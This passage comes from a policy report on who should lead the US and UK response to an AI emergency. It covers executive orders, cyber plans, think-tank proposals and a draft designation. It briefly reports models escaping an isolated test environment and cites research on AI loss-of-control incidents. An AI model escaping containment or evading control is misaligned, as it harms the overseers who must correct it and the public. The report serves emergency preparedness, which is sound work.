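The order does not put anyone in charge of an emergency response. It also fails much of the capacity check. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, and the order does not authorise anyone to require a licence for a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

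The division of labour is unclear even in the text of the order, which gives both the classified test and the voluntary scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the test and the Treasury first for the scheme, and explains that the first agency listed is the lead, but it seems to have inferred who leads.

The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose main job is evaluating advanced models. It names CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only as one of the bodies to be consulted. NIST has gained access to new models through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not cover every leading developer. CAISI can therefore test the models a company hands over and warn other agencies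 about them, but the order gives it no power to stop a release.

Congress could change this, but the bills that the Congressional Research Service describes concentrate on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security tests. Better testing might give the government earlier warning of an emergency, but someone would still have to decide how to respond.

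### A cyber plan that starts with an incident

The United States has a much better plan for an AI-enabled cyberattack, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, which dates from 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and closed public comment on 14 February 2025. Newsweek was still describing the update as a draft in November 2026.

The draft divides the lead by task. As Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, the FBI leads the investigation and the effort to counter the attackers, CISA gives technical help to the victims, and intelligence officials analyse the threat. Each lead agency manages its own coordination and resources, according to CISA (2024), and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings them together. A six-level scale, from white to black, rates the incident's severity. Black means an imminent threat to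 essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives.

This design is sensible because it does not make one agency responsible for jobs that need different skills. The coordination group would still need the written procedures that FEMA and HHS's joint command lacked in 2020. If a black-level attack cut off power or water, FEMA's disaster system would presumably start up as well, and someone would have to coordinate the two.

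The larger gap is in the first phase of the draft plan, when officials confirm a reported incident and judge whether it is significant. A new capability in an unreleased model is not an incident in this sense, because no network has been attacked and CISA has no victim to help. The plan is also of little use if a model damages something other than computers, or if a company loses control of a model without an outside attacker.

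### Another task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Clayton as its leader. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) reports that he leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

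Clayton would be an obvious choice if the president had to name someone to run an AI emergency tomorrow. But Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, which sounds more like consultation than command. Clayton also lacks authority over other departments, as Alex Azar did when he chaired the coronavirus task force. An intelligence director cannot give orders to the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security. He shares authority even over the NSA, which he oversees as an intelligence agency but which the June order directs through the defence secretary.

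### What states could do

Governors have much less power over AI than they had over schools in March 2020. A governor can disconnect the state's own computers, but it is doubtful that one state could make a company switch off a model nationwide. No court has had to decide that question in an emergency.

States have been more active before an emergency. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that office cannot see the NSA's classified tests or direct a federal response.

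The federal government may also narrow the states' role. A bipartisan discussion draft released around the time of the June order would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. There is a good case for a single set of national rules, since a model is available in every state at once. But if Congress overrode a state's reporting rule without naming a federal office to receive the reports, companies would not have to notify anyone.

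### The British list

The UK government's published list of lead departments covers 46 types of emergency, including plant pests and volcanic eruptions that disrupt air traffic, but none is for AI. The government left out a few risks on national security grounds, so it may have a secret entry for AI, but even then a hospital or company would not know whom to call.

The list covers many of the ways AI could cause harm. It assigns a lead department for disruption in each sector, whether the cause is a cyberattack or a software failure. The UK Treasury leads if banks stop working, and the health department (DHSC) leads if hospitals do. This works well when the damage stays in one sector.

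Choosing the lead department by cause works less well when the cause is uncertain. The Department of Health and Social Care leads on natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, while the Home Office leads on most deliberate releases of a biological agent. If someone used AI to design a virus, the lead would depend on how the virus got out, and investigators might not know that for weeks.

The list is also out of date. It names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in four entries, including as the lead for a national telecommunications failure. Andy Burnham abolished that department, which was also the main one for AI policy, in his first week as prime minister in July 2026, as Ball (2026) describes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. On 26 November officials updated the web page for the list, the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk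 Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), but they only removed some old guidance and left the 2023 list in place.

The business department took over the old science department's work on frontier technology and preparedness, the culture department took a unit that builds AI tools for government, and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet took the AI Security Institute. In September, ministers admitted that some parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

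Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, but it is an unlikely emergency lead because its published work is on strategy, economic growth and getting public services to use AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, "will lead" the taskforce, which reports to him and the cabinet secretary. The government cites the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but the AI Taskforce has no measure of success as clear as the number of vaccine doses bought.

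The AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge but no power to command other bodies. It is a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI and advises governments, much as SAGE advised ministers in 2020. It isn't clear that anyone in government could order a company to act. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. That finding may be slightly overstated, because ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But they would have to draft rules for AI companies during the emergency, as Taiwan's legislators drafted rules for disease control in February 2020.

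Unlike the United States, Britain has a fallback. The Cabinet Office steps in when it is not obvious who should lead or when the emergency is catastrophic. An AI emergency in Britain would therefore start with someone in charge, though possibly not someone who had planned for it.

### The attack on the benefits department

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, partly tested the British arrangements in late 2026. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished.

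On the published list, disruption to government services not covered elsewhere "would require" the Cabinet Office "to support a response". It does not specify whom the Cabinet Office would be supporting. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, describes who did what:

- Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.
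- DWP is taking forward an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments.
- The cabinet secretary is commissioning a review of every department's cyber defences.

Two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks, Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

Burnham took personal charge far faster than Boris Johnson did in 2020. The AI Security Institute's letter to him about the growing risks is dated 29 November, and he announced the committee the next day. But the announcement does not name a lead department for the attack, so someone running a council's computers would still not know which part of government to ring. DWP is also responsible for a review of its own failure, even if outside experts lead it.

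### How the plans would apply to different emergencies

The table applies both countries' published arrangements to five possible emergencies.

| Emergency | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attack on banks | FBI investigates, CISA helps victims, the Treasury deals with the sector | UK Treasury |
| Attack on many sectors at once | Cyber Unified Coordination Group, with no single lead agency | A lead for each sector, with the Cabinet Office over them if it is catastrophic |
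| AI-designed virus | HHS for health, with no settled lead for the whole government | DHSC or the Home Office, depending on how it got out |
| Dangerous capability in an unreleased model | NSA can assess hacking ability, but **no lead named** | AI Security Institute can advise, but **no lead named** |
| A company loses control of a model | **No lead named** | **No lead named**, so the Cabinet Office coordinates until the prime minister chooses one |

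### American agencies that stepped in during 2026

The fourth row of the table describes something that has already happened in the United States, more than once.

In April Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve met with banks about the danger. This was ordinary work for both, since the Treasury looks after the financial sector's security and the Federal Reserve supervises banks. The June order then put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws in every industry, without explaining the choice. The Treasury may have been chosen partly because it acted quickly in April. That would be an understandable reason, but a poor substitute for checking whether the Treasury has the capacity to run the clearinghouse.

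By July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions this as an alternative to the voluntary approach but does not identify the legal basis for it. The government can evidently get a model withdrawn, although the June order gives nobody that power.

The encryption scare that became public in December is the most informative case. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it began privately that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, according to VandeHei, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also wanted any further research confined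 to a small team working closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports and the NSA's account may be partly compatible, because pausing one line of research would not slow most AI development. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

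Much of this was within the NSA's mandate, since codes are its oldest work. It was right to tell people to move to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills for such a crisis, and calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". The companies came forward, and the government warned the public before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws.

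If the NSA made the request to pause, it was improvising, because the June order covers access to finished models shortly before their release and doesn't deal with stopping research. The NSA would not have broken any rule, since a request needs no special legal power. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". This account rests on one journalist's sources. If it is right, the United States already has something like a lead agency for dangerous AI capabilities, but states and most companies cannot plan around it because the government has not announced it.

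Some secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed warning could have told other governments where to look, but that does not excuse the confusion caused by issuing two versions of the public warning on 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). HHS and FEMA had made much the same mistake in the 2019 pandemic exercise, when they held rival briefings.

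The arrangement also depended on companies wanting to help. If one had refused to restrict its research, the NSA could have complained to the defence secretary, Clayton or the White House, but no published document specifies which of them would have had to decide what to do.

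## Choosing and writing the lead role for an AI emergency

Several think tanks and research groups have proposed who should lead in an AI emergency. Most of the American proposals favour CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates advanced models. But like the pandemic plans, they use "lead" to mean different jobs.

### What the proposals recommend

In an early proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. They also called for drills, a clearer division of duties and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, a new model makes a company's AI research ten times faster, and employees who fear the consequences do not know whom in government to tell.

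*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the "interagency lead for AI risks". But CAISI would "complement, rather than replace" other agencies, mainly by testing models and explaining the results. A separate group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would do the coordinating. CNAS based this group on the Cyber Response Group, which meets both during and between crises. The split is sensible, but someone who read only the recommendation's heading would think CAISI was in charge.

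*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding CAISI into a "CAISI+" that would coordinate the crisis response. Its director could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. That would fix CAISI's poor access to the president, but the director still couldn't command the cabinet secretaries at those meetings. Alex Azar had the same difficulty in February 2020.

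*Beyond Corporate Promises*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead favours the Department of Homeland Security. The department already works with the agencies responsible for each critical sector, and an AI emergency could spread from one sector to the next. CSET concedes that the department and its partners would need more expertise in AI.

These proposals are more specific about who should lead than about when an emergency begins. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety lab Apollo Research, sort such events into three degrees, separating minor "deviations" from serious losses of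 control partly by the level of economic damage that American officials use to define a national-level event. This gives officials a common scale, but it is a poor trigger because nobody can measure the damage until it has happened.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming a lead in advance for each class of AI crisis. The paper's pilot rated 13 government capabilities against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and concentration of power. Existing institutions could handle parts of the cyber and biological scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, most of which would take preparation. The ratings are a small team's judgements, which the team treats as illustrative, but they are consistent with the gaps in the published American and British plans.

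Having a different lead agency for each class of AI emergency puts people who know the subject in charge, as long as someone can tell which class it is, which may be hard at first. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* warns that governments could default to their cyber arrangements. If an AI system coached someone through making a biological weapon, nobody would have broken into a computer, and the cyber agency would bring in the wrong people. The best answer is probably a single phone number and a single coordinator for all AI emergencies, with a different agency running operations for each class.

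China already lists AI security incidents in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. The United States was at an earlier stage in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in a set of government slides, *AI Incident Management*.

### Four candidates and one capacity check

The table applies the capacity check to four kinds of lead, using American bodies as examples. For AI, "supply operations" means model tests, software fixes and practical help for victims.

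| | Technical institute (CAISI) | Cyber or intelligence agency (CISA, NSA) | Emergency management body (FEMA) | Unit under the head of government (National Security Council staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal powers** | Can test models that companies hand over, but cannot stop a release | Can give binding security orders to parts of government, but not to AI companies | Can assign tasks to other departments after a disaster declaration | Can pass on the president's orders to departments |
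| **Money** | About $15 million in 2026 | Existing cyber budgets | The Disaster Relief Fund, after a declaration | Almost none of its own |
| **Staff** | 20 to 30 | Many security specialists, few biologists | Thousands across the country, with little AI knowledge | Few, and a new president can replace them |
| **Supply operations** | Model tests and advice | Warnings, fixes and help for victims | Food, shelter, generators and transport | None |
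| **Access to the president** | Weak, through the Commerce Department | Good for the NSA, weaker for CISA | Good in a large disaster | Best |
| **Most suitable job** | Judging the danger | Running cyber defence | Dealing with physical damage | Coordinating the whole government |

The funding and staffing figures for CAISI come from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and from the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Both think tanks want a much larger CAISI. Estimates of the budget it would need to do its job fully run from $59 million a year (CNAS) to $155 million (the top of FAS's range). The America First Policy Institute would give it $50 million to $100 million, even though it supports the Trump administration's opposition to heavy regulation, so people can support a bigger CAISI without wanting strict rules for AI companies.

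CAISI would struggle even to staff an emergency phone line around the clock. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes about ten staff, allowing for leave and illness, and that is between a third and half of CAISI's workforce. Having an evaluator on call, reached through an operations centre that another agency already runs, would need far fewer staff.

FEMA is the strongest candidate if the power is out in six states, but it has little to offer when the only evidence of danger is a test result. It is also doubtful whether a danger that has not yet hurt anyone would justify a Stafford Act declaration. CISA and the NSA are better suited to cyberattacks than to other emergencies AI might cause.

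That leaves the White House as the best place for the coordinator, with CAISI as adviser. A president could leave the post empty, as Donald Trump did with the pandemic office, so the plan needs a deputy in an agency with permanent staff.

### How far the pandemic comparison helps

Many lessons from pandemics also apply to AI emergencies. In both, the specialists who first understand the danger may have little power to act on it, and early reports are unreliable. Governments also tend to build their response networks during a crisis instead of beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House research (2026) showing that this happened in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

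Pandemics and AI emergencies differ most in who holds the evidence. In 2020 governments had laboratories and could count cases themselves. With an unreleased model, almost all the evidence and many of the best experts are inside the company that built it, which could lose a lot of money if officials take the danger seriously. CNAS mentions a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, partly because of liability. A plan should therefore give officials their own access to the model and protect companies that report honestly.

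This concentration also has an advantage. If the model exists only in one company's data centres, a few people can cut off access to it, which was never possible with a virus. But this may not help for long, because according to CNAS, cheaper and freely downloadable models can soon do what the leading ones can. Restricting a model therefore mostly gains time, much as a lockdown did.

Some AI emergencies could also move much faster than a pandemic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that a loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt stock trading. An intelligent adversary would adapt to a fixed response, so people need to authorise and escalate the measures used against it. In both cases, officials have to decide before the emergency starts who may cut off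 a system. Other AI emergencies will be slower, as the encryption scare of 2026 was, so a plan also needs rules for a response that is still running in its third month.

Openness is also harder in an AI emergency. Governments could publish daily COVID-19 case numbers without helping the virus spread, but describing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. A foreign government that has stolen a model can also read a published emergency plan and work around it. Governments should therefore publish everyone's role but keep the technical measures secret.

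### A worked example: a sudden leap in hacking ability

Suppose a company's own tests show that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks that kept out the previous version. Nobody expected this, and the company knows of no theft or attack.

| | Who leads | What triggers the next hand-over | Who speaks to the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hour 1** | CAISI's director, or the evaluator on call | CAISI and the NSA confirm the leap, disagree about it, or still cannot tell after 12 hours | Nobody, unless the news leaks | Stop giving more people access, save all records and let government testers in |
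| **Day 1** | The White House coordinator | Testers know which systems are exposed, so CISA can start daily operations | The coordinator | List everyone who has used the model, and keep a senior decision-maker available at all hours |
| **Week 1** | The coordinator, with CISA running operations | 30 days pass without a decision that needed the White House | The coordinator and CISA's director, from one agreed text | Help software makers fix what the model finds, and delay the release |
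| **Month 3** | CISA | An attack, a theft or a similar report from a second company returns the lead to the coordinator | CISA's director | Show testers that its safeguards work before any release, and publish an account of what happened |

In **hour 1**, the company calls CISA's 24-hour operations centre, and the officer there brings in CAISI and the NSA. The call should not depend on an employee's judgement under pressure. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies define in advance which events count as incidents and report them promptly, under a system modelled partly on those in aviation and nuclear power.

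The 12-hour limit matters most when the testers disagree, because the lead moves to a higher level if they are still unsure when time runs out. In February 2020, a department that was unsure could keep the lead for weeks.

**On day 1**, the coordinator first asks the other leading developers whether their models can do the same. The coordinator then settles who distributes software fixes, because that work now belongs to the Treasury's clearinghouse. For this emergency, the clearinghouse should take its priorities from CISA, or hospitals and power companies could get two different priority lists.

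The company might also refuse to cooperate. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States, so it is a poor fit for a discovery made by an American company. The main powers of the Defense Production Act expired in September 2025, and CNAS found that Congress had not renewed them by that November. Government lawyers should already have given the coordinator an up-to-date list of what the president can order. Until Congress creates a clear duty, the government can write these obligations into its testing agreements and contracts with AI companies.

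The hardest choice in **Week 1** is whether to let defenders use the model at once. It is probably the best tool for finding the flaws it could exploit, but each new user makes theft or misuse more likely. CAISI can estimate both risks but cannot decide how much danger the country should accept, so the coordinator signs that decision. Software makers should hear about a flaw first, then the operators of essential services, then the public. The coordinator should also give allies enough information to protect their own networks.

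By **month 3**, most of the remaining work is ordinary cyber defence, which CISA can run without the White House. CAISI keeps checking other companies' models and freely downloadable ones for the same capability. If one of them has it, delaying the first company's release no longer protects anyone, and the coordinator has to reconsider the delay.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute could make the first assessment, a Cabinet Office official could coordinate, and the National Cyber Security Centre could run the defence. Ministers would also need to name a lead department. According to the UK government, that department drafts and implements any emergency regulations while the Cabinet Office coordinates. Without a named department, nobody has the job of preparing rules for AI companies. The business department is the natural choice because it now handles frontier technology.

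### A draft designation

An American version could fit on half a page:

1. **Lead and powers.** The president names an AI emergency coordinator on the National Security Council staff. In the president's name, the coordinator may direct departments to share information, staff and equipment, and may spend up to $50 million from a standing fund.
2. **Trigger.** Companies and agencies call CISA's operations centre if a model or research result creates a danger that common defences would not stop, if someone steals such a model, or if a developer loses control of one. CAISI and the NSA have 12 hours to assess the report. The coordinator takes over unless both agree that it is a false alarm.
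3. **Deputy.** CISA's director acts if the coordinator is away or the post is empty.
4. **Hand-over.** CISA runs operations for cyber dangers, HHS for biological ones and FEMA for physical damage. That agency takes the overall lead after 30 days without a decision that needed the White House. Every change goes to departments, governors and companies in one dated notice.
5. **Expert seat.** CAISI's director attends every decision meeting and may put a dissent on record. Outside experts declare their ties to AI companies.
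6. **Exercises.** The coordinator holds two a year. They include a call at night, a hand-over and a company that refuses to help. The coordinator publishes the findings within 90 days, without details that would help an attacker.
7. **End date.** The coordinator's special powers lapse after 60 days unless Congress renews them. The whole designation lapses after two years, so that someone has to revise it.

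A president could order most of this tomorrow, but the fund needs Congress.

The trigger includes research results so that it covers cases like the encryption scare. It would also have covered Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the incident OpenAI disclosed that July, in which models escaped one of its isolated test environments.

That record also shows a weakness in the draft. If models keep improving this quickly, the coordinator could face an emergency every few months, and departments would stop treating the alarms as urgent. At the two-year revision, officials should count the alarms and raise the threshold if most needed no decision from the White House.

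*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' readiness partly on whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have coordination arrangements, and whether they have held AI exercises since 2024. A government can meet the first two criteria on the day it signs a document like this one, but exercises are much harder to fake.

### Three objections

Leaders may ignore the plan and put someone else in charge, but whoever they choose can still use the preparation. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force in the days after Anthropic announced Mythos, but CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later. A new coordinator with an agreed contact list would probably have noticed that CISA was missing.

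Staffing also takes longer than an emergency allows. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends speeding up security clearances and arranging "zero-hour" contracts in advance so that the government can bring in outside experts at short notice.

**A security agency would keep too much secret.** This concern is serious and, given the NSA's part in the encryption scare, more than theoretical. CSET accepts that the government may want to keep some capabilities ambiguous while it prepares a response, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and would stop people outside government from helping. The draft limits this risk by giving the NSA a role in the assessment but not the lead role.

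It should also specify what can never stay secret for long. A reasonable rule would let the coordinator withhold how a flaw works until there is a fix, but require them to tell the public within 14 days that an emergency exists, who is leading the response and what people should do. If even that would tip off an attacker, the coordinator could ask the leaders of both parties in Congress for one extension, but would have to give written reasons. Without a limit, temporary secrecy can easily become permanent, though some officials will find 14 days too short.

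**Other departments will leave the work to the lead agency.** England's education department and FEMA's regional offices did this before COVID-19. It could do more damage in an AI emergency, if Mengesha and colleagues are right that one missing capability can make the whole response to a loss of control fail.

The designation should therefore require each department to write a single page naming its night-time contact, the powers it could use and the services it would protect first. Before each exercise, the coordinator should pick two departments at random and test their pages without warning. Officials can correct any errors this reveals, such as a wrong phone number, the same day.
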